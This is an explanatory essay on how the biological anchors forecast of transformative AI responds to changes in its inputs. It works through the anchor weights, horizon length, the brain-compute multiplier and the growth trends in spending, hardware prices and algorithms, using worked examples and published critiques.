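# How sensitive the biological anchors AI forecast is to its inputs

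## How the forecast turns its inputs into a date

The biological anchors forecast estimates when developers will be able to afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released it in draft in 2020. Because the human brain is a working example of general intelligence, Cotra used several estimates of the computation behind a brain as guides to the computation needed to train an AI of roughly similar ability. She then projected when someone could pay for that much computation. With her best-guess inputs, the model gives a 50% chance that this will be possible by about 2052.

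In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra traced forecasts of this general type to Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others in the 1990s, who estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI once a machine as powerful as a brain cost $1,000 or $10,000. That reasoning pointed to some year between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought it left out the large amount of computation needed to find the right program for such a machine to run. With current methods that search is training, and she set out to estimate how much computation it would take.

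The structure of the forecast has held up better than its date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) credited Cotra with foreseeing that more computation would drive AI progress, but judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Other people have put their own inputs into the same model, or closely similar ones, and got medians from about 2030 to past 2100. Announcing the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra wrote that she had concentrated on the framework and that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well".

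### Six guesses at the computation required

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The quantities are very large, so they are written in powers of ten, where 1e28 means a 1 followed by 28 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

The forecast's central quantity is the training requirement, the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra estimated it as a probability distribution built from six anchors. Each anchor is a hypothesis that uses a biological quantity to estimate the requirement, and Cotra weighted each one by her probability that it is correct.

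| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All the computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 5% | 1e28 |
| Short-horizon neural network | The brain's computation per second; one learning signal per 1 to 1,000 seconds | 20% | 1e31 |
| Genome | The brain's computation per second; a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 3e33 |
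| Medium-horizon neural network | The brain's computation per second; one learning signal per 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3e34 |
| Long-horizon neural network | The brain's computation per second; one learning signal per 12 days to 32 years | 15% | 1e38 |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 1e41 |
| Unassigned | Reserve in case every anchor is far too low | 10% | none |

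The lifetime and evolution anchors count computation directly. Cotra's central figure for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, and 32 years is about a billion seconds, so a lifetime takes roughly 1e24 FLOP. Her median for the lifetime anchor is four orders of magnitude higher. A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI gives two reasons for adjusting upward: human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and a very low requirement would imply that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, already had a substantial chance of being transformative. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that about 1e21 of them were alive at any moment. Over more than a billion years, that comes to 1e41 FLOP.

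The neural network anchors start from the size of the finished model, which Cotra assumed would perform about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. From that she inferred how many parameters it would have (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and from the parameters, how many data points it would need. She defined the horizon length as how much experience, in subjective seconds, a model must process to get one useful learning signal, which counts as one data point. A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. A language model can learn something from every word it tries to predict. A StarCraft player may have to finish a ten-minute game to find out whether it won, and an animal under natural selection gets one signal in a lifetime. A horizon a thousand times longer makes the training computation required a thousand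 times larger, because each data point takes that much more computation to process.

The genome anchor uses the same machinery with far fewer parameters and a horizon of years.

Accounts of the report differ slightly. Epoch AI lists the short-horizon weight as 15% and the long-horizon weight as 20%, the reverse of the table above, and rounds the medians for those two anchors to 1e32 and 1e37. The weights on the three neural network anchors add up to 65% either way. The rounding is tiny compared with the width of the whole distribution, which Cotra put at about 22 orders of magnitude in a conversation with Filan. She also told him that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise".

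### What a developer can afford

Three trends determine how much of that requirement a developer can meet in a given year. Cotra projected them from 2025 to 2100. She started in 2025 because she expected spending on the largest training runs to jump before then and grow more slowly afterwards.

In Cotra's best guess, the price of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the most expensive training run is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every two years until it approaches a ceiling of 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the largest national economy. From there it can grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year. Rose Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, notes that Cotra's reasoning for 2025 to 2040 gives a doubling time for spending of two years, while the model uses 2.5.

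Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach the same result. Cotra assumed that it halves this requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a maximum total reduction that also differs between anchors.

Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the physical computation a developer can buy. Multiplying that by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute, the equivalent amount of computation using 2020 algorithms.

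### The crossing condition

Holden Karnofsky (2021) explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the model's date is when AI labs can afford the training run. He estimated that training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months of thought would have cost around a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world. To find the date, the forecast projects how this cost will fall and how lab budgets will grow.

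Write S(t) for spending in year t, P(t) for FLOP per dollar, R for the training requirement with 2020 algorithms, and A(t) for the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. The computation becomes affordable when

S(t) × P(t) = R ÷ A(t)

Everything in this equation is a product or a quotient, so it gets easier in logarithms. In base ten:

log S(t) + log P(t) + log A(t) = log R

Measured in orders of magnitude, the growth rates of the three trends add together. A quantity that doubles every d years grows by 0.301 ÷ d orders of magnitude a year, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301. If growth is steady, the waiting time in years is the gap between the compute requirement and today's effective compute, in orders of magnitude, divided by the sum of the three growth rates.

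Meeting this condition means that someone could afford to train the model by then, but it does not establish that anyone will have done so. Cotra told Filan that she used affordability as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. It could arrive sooner if a collection of specialised systems did the job before any single model could, or later if suitable data or training environments were missing. Filan suggested that running time could also cause a delay, since 1e30 FLOP would take more than 300 years on hardware that performs 1e20 FLOP/s. Cotra replied that very large training runs can process most of their data in parallel. A run with 100 million data points might process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 steps in sequence. She was less sure that this would solve the problem for the anchors that require the most computation, and acknowledged that a fuller treatment might push the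 late end of the forecast later.

### A worked example

The simplified calculation below, which does not appear in Cotra's report, shows how the model turns one set of inputs into a date. It uses the median of the medium-horizon anchor, 3e34 FLOP, and assumes that all three trends continue at a constant rate.

The figure of 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar for 2025 is newer than the other numbers. It comes from Cotra's 2022 revision, as reported by Hadshar. Cotra's original 2020 estimate used the rental price of an older chip. Her revision accounted for a better chip, the discounts that large companies get, and the larger share of a chip's capacity that developers had learned to use. Together these corrections raised the figure almost tenfold.

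| | In 2025 | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1 billion | 2 years | 0.15 | $160 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 | 2.5 years | 0.12 | 2.2e20 |
| Algorithmic gain since 2020 | 5.7 times | 2 years | 0.15 | 890 times |
| Effective compute | 2.1e28 FLOP | | 0.42 | 3e34 FLOP |

In 2025, $1 billion buys 3.8e27 FLOP. Five years of algorithmic progress have halved the requirement two and a half times, a factor of 5.7, so those FLOP are equivalent to 2.1e28 without that progress. The original requirement is 3e34 FLOP, which leaves a gap of about 6.1 orders of magnitude. (Without the progress made before 2025, the gap would be 6.9.) At 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, the gap takes 14.6 years to close, which gives a date of roughly 2040.

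The same arithmetic gives an exchange rate between computation and time. While all three trends hold, one order of magnitude is worth 2.4 years.

### From one path to a probability

The full model does this for the whole distribution of requirements. For each year and each anchor, it works out the probability that the requirement is no greater than the effective compute a developer can afford. It then multiplies that probability by the anchor's weight and adds the results:

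chance by year t = sum over anchors of wᵢ × Fᵢ( S(t) × P(t) × Aᵢ(t) )

Here wᵢ is the weight of an anchor, Aᵢ(t) is its algorithmic gain, and Fᵢ is the probability that the requirement is at or below the amount in the brackets if that anchor is right. The total cannot exceed 90% because 10% of the weight is not assigned to any anchor.

The best-guess output is a 10% chance by about 2032, 50% by 2052 and 75% by about 2085. Published summaries differ slightly. Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) puts the 10% mark at 2031, and Epoch AI gives 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Below, "median date" means the year by which the model gives a 50% chance that the required computation is affordable.

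The median date is 2052, although the single path crosses in 2040. The anchors that require the most compute affect the median less than their size suggests. Counting up from the anchor that requires the least compute, lifetime, short horizon and genome have a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. If the anchors did not overlap, the halfway point of the distribution would be at the 3e34 FLOP of the worked example. They do overlap, so this is only approximate. Cotra also took some probability away from the lowest compute requirements, which moves the halfway point up somewhat. She explained to Filan that if a transformative model had cost a million dollars to train, someone would very probably have trained one already, but she could not say whether they would have at $30 billion.

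Part of the difference comes from the price of computation. The 2052 result uses Cotra's original figure, which implies about 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025. Using that figure in the worked example moves the crossing from 2040 to about 2042.

The larger part probably comes from the assumption of steady growth. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) describes each of the three trends in Cotra's model as a logistic curve, which rises at a nearly constant exponential rate and then flattens towards a limit. By the crossing, the path in the worked example needs an algorithmic gain of 890, close to the medium-horizon anchor's ceiling of 1,000, and spending is not far from its own ceiling. Once both have flattened, almost all the remaining growth comes from the falling price of computation, with a little from economic growth. The total rate drops from 0.42 orders of magnitude a year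 to about 0.13, so each order of magnitude takes 7.5 years instead of 2.4. The price trend also flattens, after six orders of magnitude, so even this rate is optimistic for the last stretch. A shortfall of 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would delay the date by less than four years under steady growth, can therefore delay it by more than a decade.

The same slowdown explains the forecast's long late tail. The cumulative probability reaches 50% by 2052 but doesn't reach 75% until 2085. The long-horizon and evolution medians are about 3.5 and 6.5 orders of magnitude above the medium-horizon median, and available computation grows at the slow rate over most of that range. In 2100 there is still a 22% chance that the required computation is out of reach, including the unassigned 10%.

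These percentiles reflect uncertainty about only one input, the training requirement, which is the amount of computation needed to train a transformative model. Price, spending and algorithmic progress each follow a single fixed curve, a choice that Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research criticised in a passage that Alexander quotes. The spread from 2032 to 2085 therefore assumes that Cotra's three growth curves are exactly right.

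### What a sensitivity analysis measures

A sensitivity analysis measures how far a model's output moves when its inputs change. The simplest version, a one-at-a-time analysis, changes one input and keeps the others fixed. The worked example is small enough to do this by hand.

Multiplying the training requirement by ten moves the crossing 2.4 years later. Lengthening the doubling time of spending from 2 years to 2.5, the discrepancy that Hadshar noted, delays it by about one year. A factor of ten and half a year of doubling time are not comparable steps, so which input matters more depends on how large a change in each is reasonable. For the requirement, the reasonable range is very wide. Cotra's distribution covers some 22 orders of magnitude, which at 2.4 years each is more than half a century, even if growth does not slow.

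The effect of changing one input also depends on which others stay fixed. Suppose algorithms improve twice as fast as Cotra assumed, halving the requirement every year from 2020. With no ceiling on algorithmic progress, the crossing in the worked example comes about five years earlier, in 2034. With the ceiling of 1,000, algorithms reach their limit by 2030, and further progress depends on more spending and cheaper chips. The crossing then comes less than half a year earlier than at Cotra's assumed pace, so an analyst who kept the ceiling would conclude that the pace of algorithmic progress barely affects the date.

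Published judgements also differ on which input matters most. When Filan asked Cotra which parameters were most important to get right, she named the brain's computation per second and then the horizon length, both of which are used to calculate the training requirement. Alexander, who had several years of observed trends to draw on, attributed most of the error in her date to the pace of algorithmic progress. Hadshar put the forecasts from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model and found that the doubling time of spending made the biggest difference. But the tournament had not asked about the training requirement, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for it, and spending ranked first only among the inputs that changed.

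## Inputs that set how much computation is needed

A critic of Cotra's training requirement can dispute three of its inputs: the weights on the anchors, the horizon length, and the efficiency multiplier, which is the computation per second a transformative model needs relative to the human brain. Changing the weights directly raises or lowers the probability curve, so the number of years the forecast date moves depends on how steep the curve is. Changing the horizon length or the multiplier changes the FLOP required, so the effect on the date depends on how fast effective compute is growing at the time.

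### Moving weight between anchors

The chance for each year is a weighted sum over the anchors. Suppose a forecaster takes a share δ of the weight from an anchor that becomes affordable late, such as evolution, and gives it to one that becomes affordable early, such as lifetime. Then

new chance by year t = old chance by year t + δ × ( F_early(t) − F_late(t) )

If we assume for simplicity that, around the median year, the early anchor's requirement is certainly affordable and the late anchor's is certainly unaffordable, the bracket equals 1 and the curve rises by δ. The new median is then the year in which the old curve stood at 50% minus δ. For ten percentage points of weight, that is the year in which the original forecast reached 40%.

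The best-guess forecast reaches 18% by 2036, according to a table in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, and 47% by 2050, according to Epoch AI. Interpolating between these figures, at about 2.1 percentage points a year, puts the 40% mark in late 2046, a little over five years before 2052.

Moving ten percentage points of weight from an early anchor to a late one shifts the median to the year when the original curve reaches 60%. That curve rises only from 50% in 2052 to 75% in 2085, or about 0.76 points a year, so it reaches 60% in about 2065. In this direction, the same ten-point change moves the median by about 13 years.

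| Ten points of weight move from | Old percentile that becomes the median | New median date |
|---|---|---|
| Late anchor to early anchor | 40% | 2047 |
| Medium horizon to early anchor | 45% | 2049 |
| No change | 50% | 2052 |
| Medium horizon to late anchor | 55% | 2059 |
| Early anchor to late anchor | 60% | 2065 |

Moving weight away from the medium-horizon anchor has about half the effect, because at the median date the computation it requires has a roughly even chance of being affordable.

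The later dates are rougher estimates than the earlier ones. Because the curve flattens over time, it runs above a straight line drawn from 2052 to 2085 and probably reaches 60% some years before 2065. A straight line to the 78% mark in 2100 would make the delay 17 years, which is too long for the same reason. The simplifying assumption also exaggerates both shifts, since each anchor covers many orders of magnitude. If the early anchor were 85% likely to be affordable around the median and the late one 15%, ten points of weight would move the curve by only seven points. The advance would then shrink to about four years and the delay to about nine, still more than twice as long.

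Even the five-point swap between the short-horizon and long-horizon weights in Epoch AI's summary would make the model's median up to six or seven years later than Cotra's.

The simplifying assumption isn't needed for the unassigned 10%, because the model treats that share as unaffordable for the whole century. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, thought a reserve of 25% could also be defensible, but could not see how 50% could be defended. Raising the reserve to 25% and shrinking the six anchors in proportion multiplies the whole curve by 75/90. The median then moves to the year when the old curve reached 60%, which is again 2065. With no reserve, the median would be 2049, only three years earlier than with the 10% reserve, and with a reserve of 50%, the modeled probability could never exceed 50%.

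Cotra set the weights starting with the anchors that require the most computation. She first judged that there was a 90% chance that the amount in the evolution anchor or less would suffice, and an 80% chance that the amount in the long-horizon anchor or less would. She then divided the 80% by judgement, choosing weights for the four anchors that require less computation and giving the remaining 15% to the long-horizon anchor. She could see how someone might put the 80% closer to a third. Then the evolution anchor would have to supply much of the probability needed to reach 50%, and the median would move to late in the century or beyond it. The weights she was willing to consider therefore differ by much more than ten points. Hobbhahn later chose his own weights, and David Roodman, an economist who reviewed the report, objected to mixing the anchors at all.

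Cotra had some evidence against the lowest estimates, because models that were nowhere near transformative had already used far more experience than a person gets. By her count, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text and AlphaStar had played 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft, which is hard to reconcile with the lifetime anchor. She corrected for requirements so low that someone would already have met them. The correction sets the probability to about zero below 1e23 FLOP, the size of the AlphaStar run, and fades out by 1e27. It removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and hardly changed the others.

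The evidence is less direct at the high end of the range. Cotra estimates that the whole AlphaStar training run used less computation than animal nervous systems together perform in one second, yet AlphaStar plays StarCraft well. This suggests that natural selection is a very wasteful way to find useful abilities, but it doesn't show how much of that waste human engineers can avoid when they are trying to build a transformative model.

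### How horizon length changes the requirement

For the neural network anchors, Cotra calculated the requirement as

requirement = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and H is the horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point. The remaining terms give the number of data points. P is the number of parameters, and K and α describe how data needs grow with model size. Cotra estimated α at about 0.8 from theory and experiments on existing models, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

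She applied the formula to the smaller problem of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People need a few hours to learn a new game well, and she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, the model needs about 6.5e10 data points, and training takes 2e25 FLOP. That would have cost $200 million at the prices she assumed for 2020, which in her view explained why nobody had done it.

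Under the genome anchor, the number of data points would depend on the size of the genome, which is about the same in mice and people, and the same training run would cost only a few million dollars. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way and failed, so Cotra counted the example as substantial evidence against the genome anchor and gave it a weight of 10%.

Horizon length is a multiplier in the formula. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and, "somewhat arbitrarily", divided the range into three equal parts. Within each part, she treated every tenfold band as equally likely.

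| Anchor | Horizon, in subjective seconds | Middle of the range | Median requirement (FLOP) | Single-path date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 | 32 seconds | 1e31 | 2033 |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 1,000,000 to 1,000,000,000 | 1 year | 1e38 | 2048 |

(Her text has the long range starting at 8.8 hours. This must be a slip, because that is the middle of the medium range and she describes all three as equally wide.)

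The published medians are about 3.5 orders of magnitude apart, half an order more than the formula implies, probably because of rounding. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander reduces the calculation for a brain-sized model to H × 1e30 FLOP, which gives 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 for the three horizons. On a logarithmic scale, 3e31 is almost halfway between 1e31 and 1e32, so Cotra could have rounded it down and Epoch AI could have rounded it up. Half an order of magnitude moves the forecast by a little over a year.

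The dates in the table assume the same steady growth as the worked example. For the long-horizon anchor, dividing 3.5 orders of magnitude by 0.42 a year adds about eight years to 2040. For the short-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that algorithms improve more slowly, halving the requirement every three years instead of two, which moves the crossing from 2031 to 2033.

Increasing the computation needed for training by a factor of thousands delays the forecast date by only seven or eight years, because effective compute grows exponentially. Lengthening the interval between learning signals from half a minute to a year delays it by 15 years.

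That holds only while growth is steady. Training the long-horizon model in 2048 would cost almost $3 trillion, about six times Cotra's ceiling for one training run. If spending instead stops at 1% of an economy that was worth $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, and algorithmic progress stops at the 10,000-fold gain Cotra allowed for this anchor, the crossing moves to about 2055. The step from medium to long horizons then takes 15 years instead of eight.

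### Why the horizon is so hard to estimate

Cotra called horizon length "currently my biggest source of uncertainty". Her case for a long horizon assumes that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods are much less efficient, and she thought they were unlikely to catch up soon, so developers would have to train a model that has its own, better way of learning. In animals, natural selection produced that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. Developers might likewise have to watch two similar models for months of subjective time to find out which one learns better.

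She also listed several ways to avoid this problem. A person can reward a model immediately for a step that will help later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers can break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning and train the model on those. Some skills learned on short problems carry over to long ones, and others are simple enough to learn from a few long examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes, because it was so good at fast combat that it needed only mediocre strategy.

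A real training run would mix skills with different horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of the data must be year-long examples, the average horizon is at least 1% of a year, or about four days, which is in the medium range. At 10%, the average is over a month, which is in the long range. Cotra also tried a model with ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. That is a difference of about 150,000 times, which under steady growth moves the forecast date 12 years later. Nobody knew the right value of q, and Cotra thought different intuitions about the mixture explained much of the disagreement about dates among the people she had talked to.

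Later experiments suggest that the simple multiplier overstates how many samples long horizons require. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes tests on several game environments and on a toy task with an adjustable horizon, built from images of handwritten digits. In the toy task, the number of samples needed was the sum of a fixed part, which depends on the task, and a part proportional to the horizon. If the fixed part makes up 99% of the samples at a short horizon, a horizon a thousand times longer multiplies the total by only 11, whereas if it makes up almost none of them, the total grows nearly a thousandfold, as Cotra assumed. The toy task did not include sparse rewards, though, and a long task in which success is rarely visible could need more samples than this rule predicts.

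In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that AI progress has already ruled out horizons of seconds. He relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. By early 2026, models could do most tasks that take a person seconds and some that take hours, and they still weren't transformative. But METR measures the length of task a trained model can finish, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind one learning signal during training. If short-horizon training carries over to long tasks, which Cotra listed as a possibility, a model could work for hours or days without ever having been trained with a long horizon. The METR results are therefore weak evidence about which of the three ranges is right.

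### Model size counts almost twice

With Cotra's efficiency multiplier of ten, F is 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, had found that human technologies tend to use ten to a thousand times as much energy as their counterparts in nature. Cotra considered a brain's computation per second similar to energy use, and chose the low end of that range.

The multiplier affects the requirement twice. A model that does more computation per second costs more to run on each data point. It also has more parameters, on Cotra's assumption that the ratio between the two stays fixed, and more parameters need more data. She set P at about F ÷ 30, or 3e14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. Putting that into the formula gives

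requirement ∝ F × F^α = F^(1 + α) = F^1.8

A tenfold increase in the multiplier therefore raises the requirement by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. Under steady growth, computation takes 4.3 years to grow that much, compared with 2.4 years to grow tenfold. If a transformative model needed only as much computation per second as a brain, the single path would cross in about 2035 instead of 2040. If it needed a hundred times as much, the path would cross in about 2044. In the full model, the increase would cause a longer delay, because by the 2050s each factor of ten takes about 7.5 years, so a factor of 63 takes more than 13.

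An error in the estimate of the brain's own computation has the same effect, since F is the product of the two. This may be why Cotra put the brain's computation ahead of horizon length in her answer to Filan, although she calls the horizon the larger source of uncertainty in her report. She allowed about three orders of magnitude on either side for how the model's size might compare with the brain's. Those six orders become almost 11 in the requirement when raised to the power 1.8, while the range of horizons from one second to 32 years covers nine.

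The ratio of computation to parameters is uncertain too. Cotra calculated that existing types of neural network, running at human speed, would use between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model with her central F could then have from 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. The number of parameters, P, affects only the amount of data, so a range of four orders of magnitude in P changes the computation requirement by 3.2 orders of magnitude, or between seven and eight years under steady growth.

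The exponent changed in 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that computation is best used by increasing parameters and data in equal proportion. This makes α equal to 1, so a tenfold larger multiplier requires a hundred times more computation. In a discussion of that result with nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would need ten times more computation than Cotra had estimated, because 100,000 to the power 0.2 is 10. He concluded that this would delay her forecast date by a few years.

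Oddly, a discovery about how to train models more efficiently makes the forecast later because, as nostalgebraist explained, Cotra took the size of the model from the brain and held it fixed. In practice, the discovery lets developers get the same performance from a smaller model, but the forecast still assumes the larger one. The effect is smaller than Hilton's figure suggests, since Cotra had not treated an exponent of 0.8 as certain and had already given substantial probability to values of 1 and above.

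### When high and low anchors cancel

This uncertainty may matter less than it seems. Alexander also claims in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so a forecaster could keep only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days and the estimates would barely change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, took nearly the opposite view when discussing the results Hadshar had published. He considered the distribution of the training requirement by far the most important input, and the most subjective. When he replaced it with one he found reasonable and kept Cotra's other inputs, he got a median of about 2030. He added that a distribution more extreme than hers could push the date as far into the future as anyone liked.

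Alexander's claim holds for the median. The three anchors that require less computation than the medium-horizon anchor have 35% of the weight, and the two that require more, together with the unassigned reserve, also have 35%. Removing both groups therefore leaves the halfway point in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. The weighted mean of the six medians, taken in logarithms, is also close to the medium-horizon median, at about 3.5e34 FLOP compared with 3e34.

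The rest of the forecast would change more. The early anchors account for much of the 10% chance by about 2032, and the late ones, with the reserve, account for most of the 22% chance that the computation is still out of reach in 2100. Any estimate of how likely a very early or very late date is therefore needs to include them. Alexander was unsure whether the balance between the early and late anchors showed the method working or was good luck. Cotra chose the weights by judgement, and the arithmetic doesn't require the two sides to be equal.

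Some careful work on the anchors makes little difference to the median. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt) estimates the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and converts it into computation at the efficiency of a human body. The result is an upper bound of 2e40 FLOP for the evolution anchor, a fifth of Cotra's 1e41. But the anchor has a weight of only 10%, and almost none of its range would be affordable by 2052. Even if the revision made the anchor five percentage points more likely to be affordable by then, the total probability of transformative AI by that year would rise by half a percentage point, and the median would move by a few months.

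Errors cancel only when they point in opposite directions, and most of the anchors share several inputs. The three neural network anchors, the genome anchor and the lifetime anchor, which together have 80% of the weight, all use the same figure for the brain's computation per second. If that figure is ten times too high, correcting it lowers all three neural network requirements by a factor of about 63 and the other two by a factor of ten, and no anchor's requirement rises to offset this.

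Kokotajlo's date requires a shift of this kind. On the steady path, a developer in 2030 can afford about 3e30 FLOP of effective compute, so the distribution's median would have to drop from roughly 3e34 to 3e30. That drop is four orders of magnitude, or about five with Cotra's original price for computation. It is modest compared with the distribution's full range, which extends from 1e24 to 1e50 according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

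Two ordinary disagreements with Cotra can change the estimate of the computation needed by about four orders of magnitude in either direction. A forecaster who thinks that horizons are short, a view to which Cotra gave 20% weight, lowers the estimate by three orders of magnitude. Assuming that a transformative model needs three times as much computation per second as a brain, instead of ten times, lowers it by nearly one more. A forecaster who disagrees equally far in the other direction, with long horizons and a model that needs 30 times as much computation per second as a brain, raises the estimate by four. At 7.5 years for each order of magnitude, that forecaster's median falls in the 2080s at the earliest.

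## Inputs that set how fast the gap closes

Each factor of ten in the training requirement adds 2.4 to 7.5 years to the forecast, depending on how many of the three trends are still growing when the computation is needed. Cotra's model caps each trend. These caps explain how Alexander could relay a claim in 2022 that the forecast was insensitive to algorithmic progress, then blame the forecast's failure on that same input in 2026.

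The single-path dates below extend the worked example and do not appear in Cotra's report. Each trend now grows at a constant rate until it reaches its ceiling, so growth slows later and more abruptly than on Cotra's curves, which flatten gradually.

### Years per order of magnitude

Economic growth of 3% a year closes the gap by only 0.013 orders of magnitude a year. Algorithms that improve threefold a year close it by 0.48, about three times the 0.15 that Cotra assumed for the medium-horizon anchor.

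Before any trend reaches its ceiling, equal increases in the three growth rates have similar effects on the forecast date. An extra 0.01 orders of magnitude a year makes the date about four months earlier if it comes from faster growth in spending or a faster fall in prices. If it comes from algorithms, the date is five or six months earlier, because algorithmic gains count from 2020 instead of 2025.

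The ceilings change the exchange rate.

| What is still growing | Orders of magnitude per year | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithms | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| FLOP per dollar and algorithms; spending follows GDP | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| Spending and FLOP per dollar; algorithms at their ceiling | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| FLOP per dollar; spending follows GDP; algorithms at their ceiling | 0.13 | 7.5 |
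| Only GDP | 0.013 | 78 |

The central path crosses the requirement in the middle of 2039, a few months before algorithms reach their ceiling and less than three years before spending does. Raising the requirement therefore delays the crossing by more than lowering it by the same factor brings it forward. If the requirement is ten times lower, the crossing comes 2.4 years earlier, in 2037. If it is ten times higher, the crossing comes more than four years later, in 2044, and if it is a hundred times higher, in 2051.

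### Where the algorithmic rate came from

Cotra based her estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown counted the FLOP needed to train later networks to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, which amounts to a halving every 16 months.

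The halving time depends somewhat on how Hernandez and Brown measured it. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, which lengthens the halving time only to about 17 months. The choice of task matters much more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, a halving time of six months. They found even faster gains in Go and Dota 2, but over a year or less and mostly from the work of single research groups.

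Cotra lengthened the 16-month halving time for ImageNet to between two and three and a half years. ImageNet is a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers were trying to improve directly. No transformative model exists yet, so researchers can't measure and improve one directly, and any gains have to carry over from other tasks. She also thought that halving the requirement might take progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Her second reference point was Christiano's reading of an earlier survey of six fields, in which halving times ran from 13 to 36 months.

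In a passage that Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic trends and had thought about them less than any other main component. She saw "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected some readers to adjust the other way.

Hernandez and Brown gave a reason for doing so. Their method measures progress only after a network first reaches the target, so it leaves out the advances that made the target reachable. They suggested that scaling up an early game-playing network to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, could easily have taken a thousand times more computation than AlphaGo used. No system has yet reached the level of a transformative model, so the forecast most needs an estimate of the progress their method leaves out.

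Software progress in chess looks far larger when measured at the 2015 level of play than at the 1995 level, because the old programs barely improve with more computation. In a discussion that Alexander reproduces in *Biological Anchors*, Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a modern one. Twenty years of better software would have let a team win that championship with about 50 times less computation. That means the computation needed halved every three and a half years, which is as slow as any rate Cotra assumed.

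On the central path with no ceiling on algorithmic progress, Cotra's adjustment moves the crossing by only three years, from 2037 if the compute requirement halves every 16 months to 2040 if it halves every two years. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later estimated that better algorithms double effective compute about every nine months, with an uncertainty range from under four months to over two years.

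### How much algorithms can improve

Cotra also limited the total improvement between 2020 and 2100. She assumed that the anchors with the largest requirements left the most room for better methods.

| Anchor | Halving time | Ceiling by 2100 | Year the ceiling is reached | Single-path date | Date if algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times | 2043 | 2025 | 2025 |
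| Short horizon | 3 years | 100 times | 2040 | 2033 | 2030 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times | 2050 | 2040 | 2036 |
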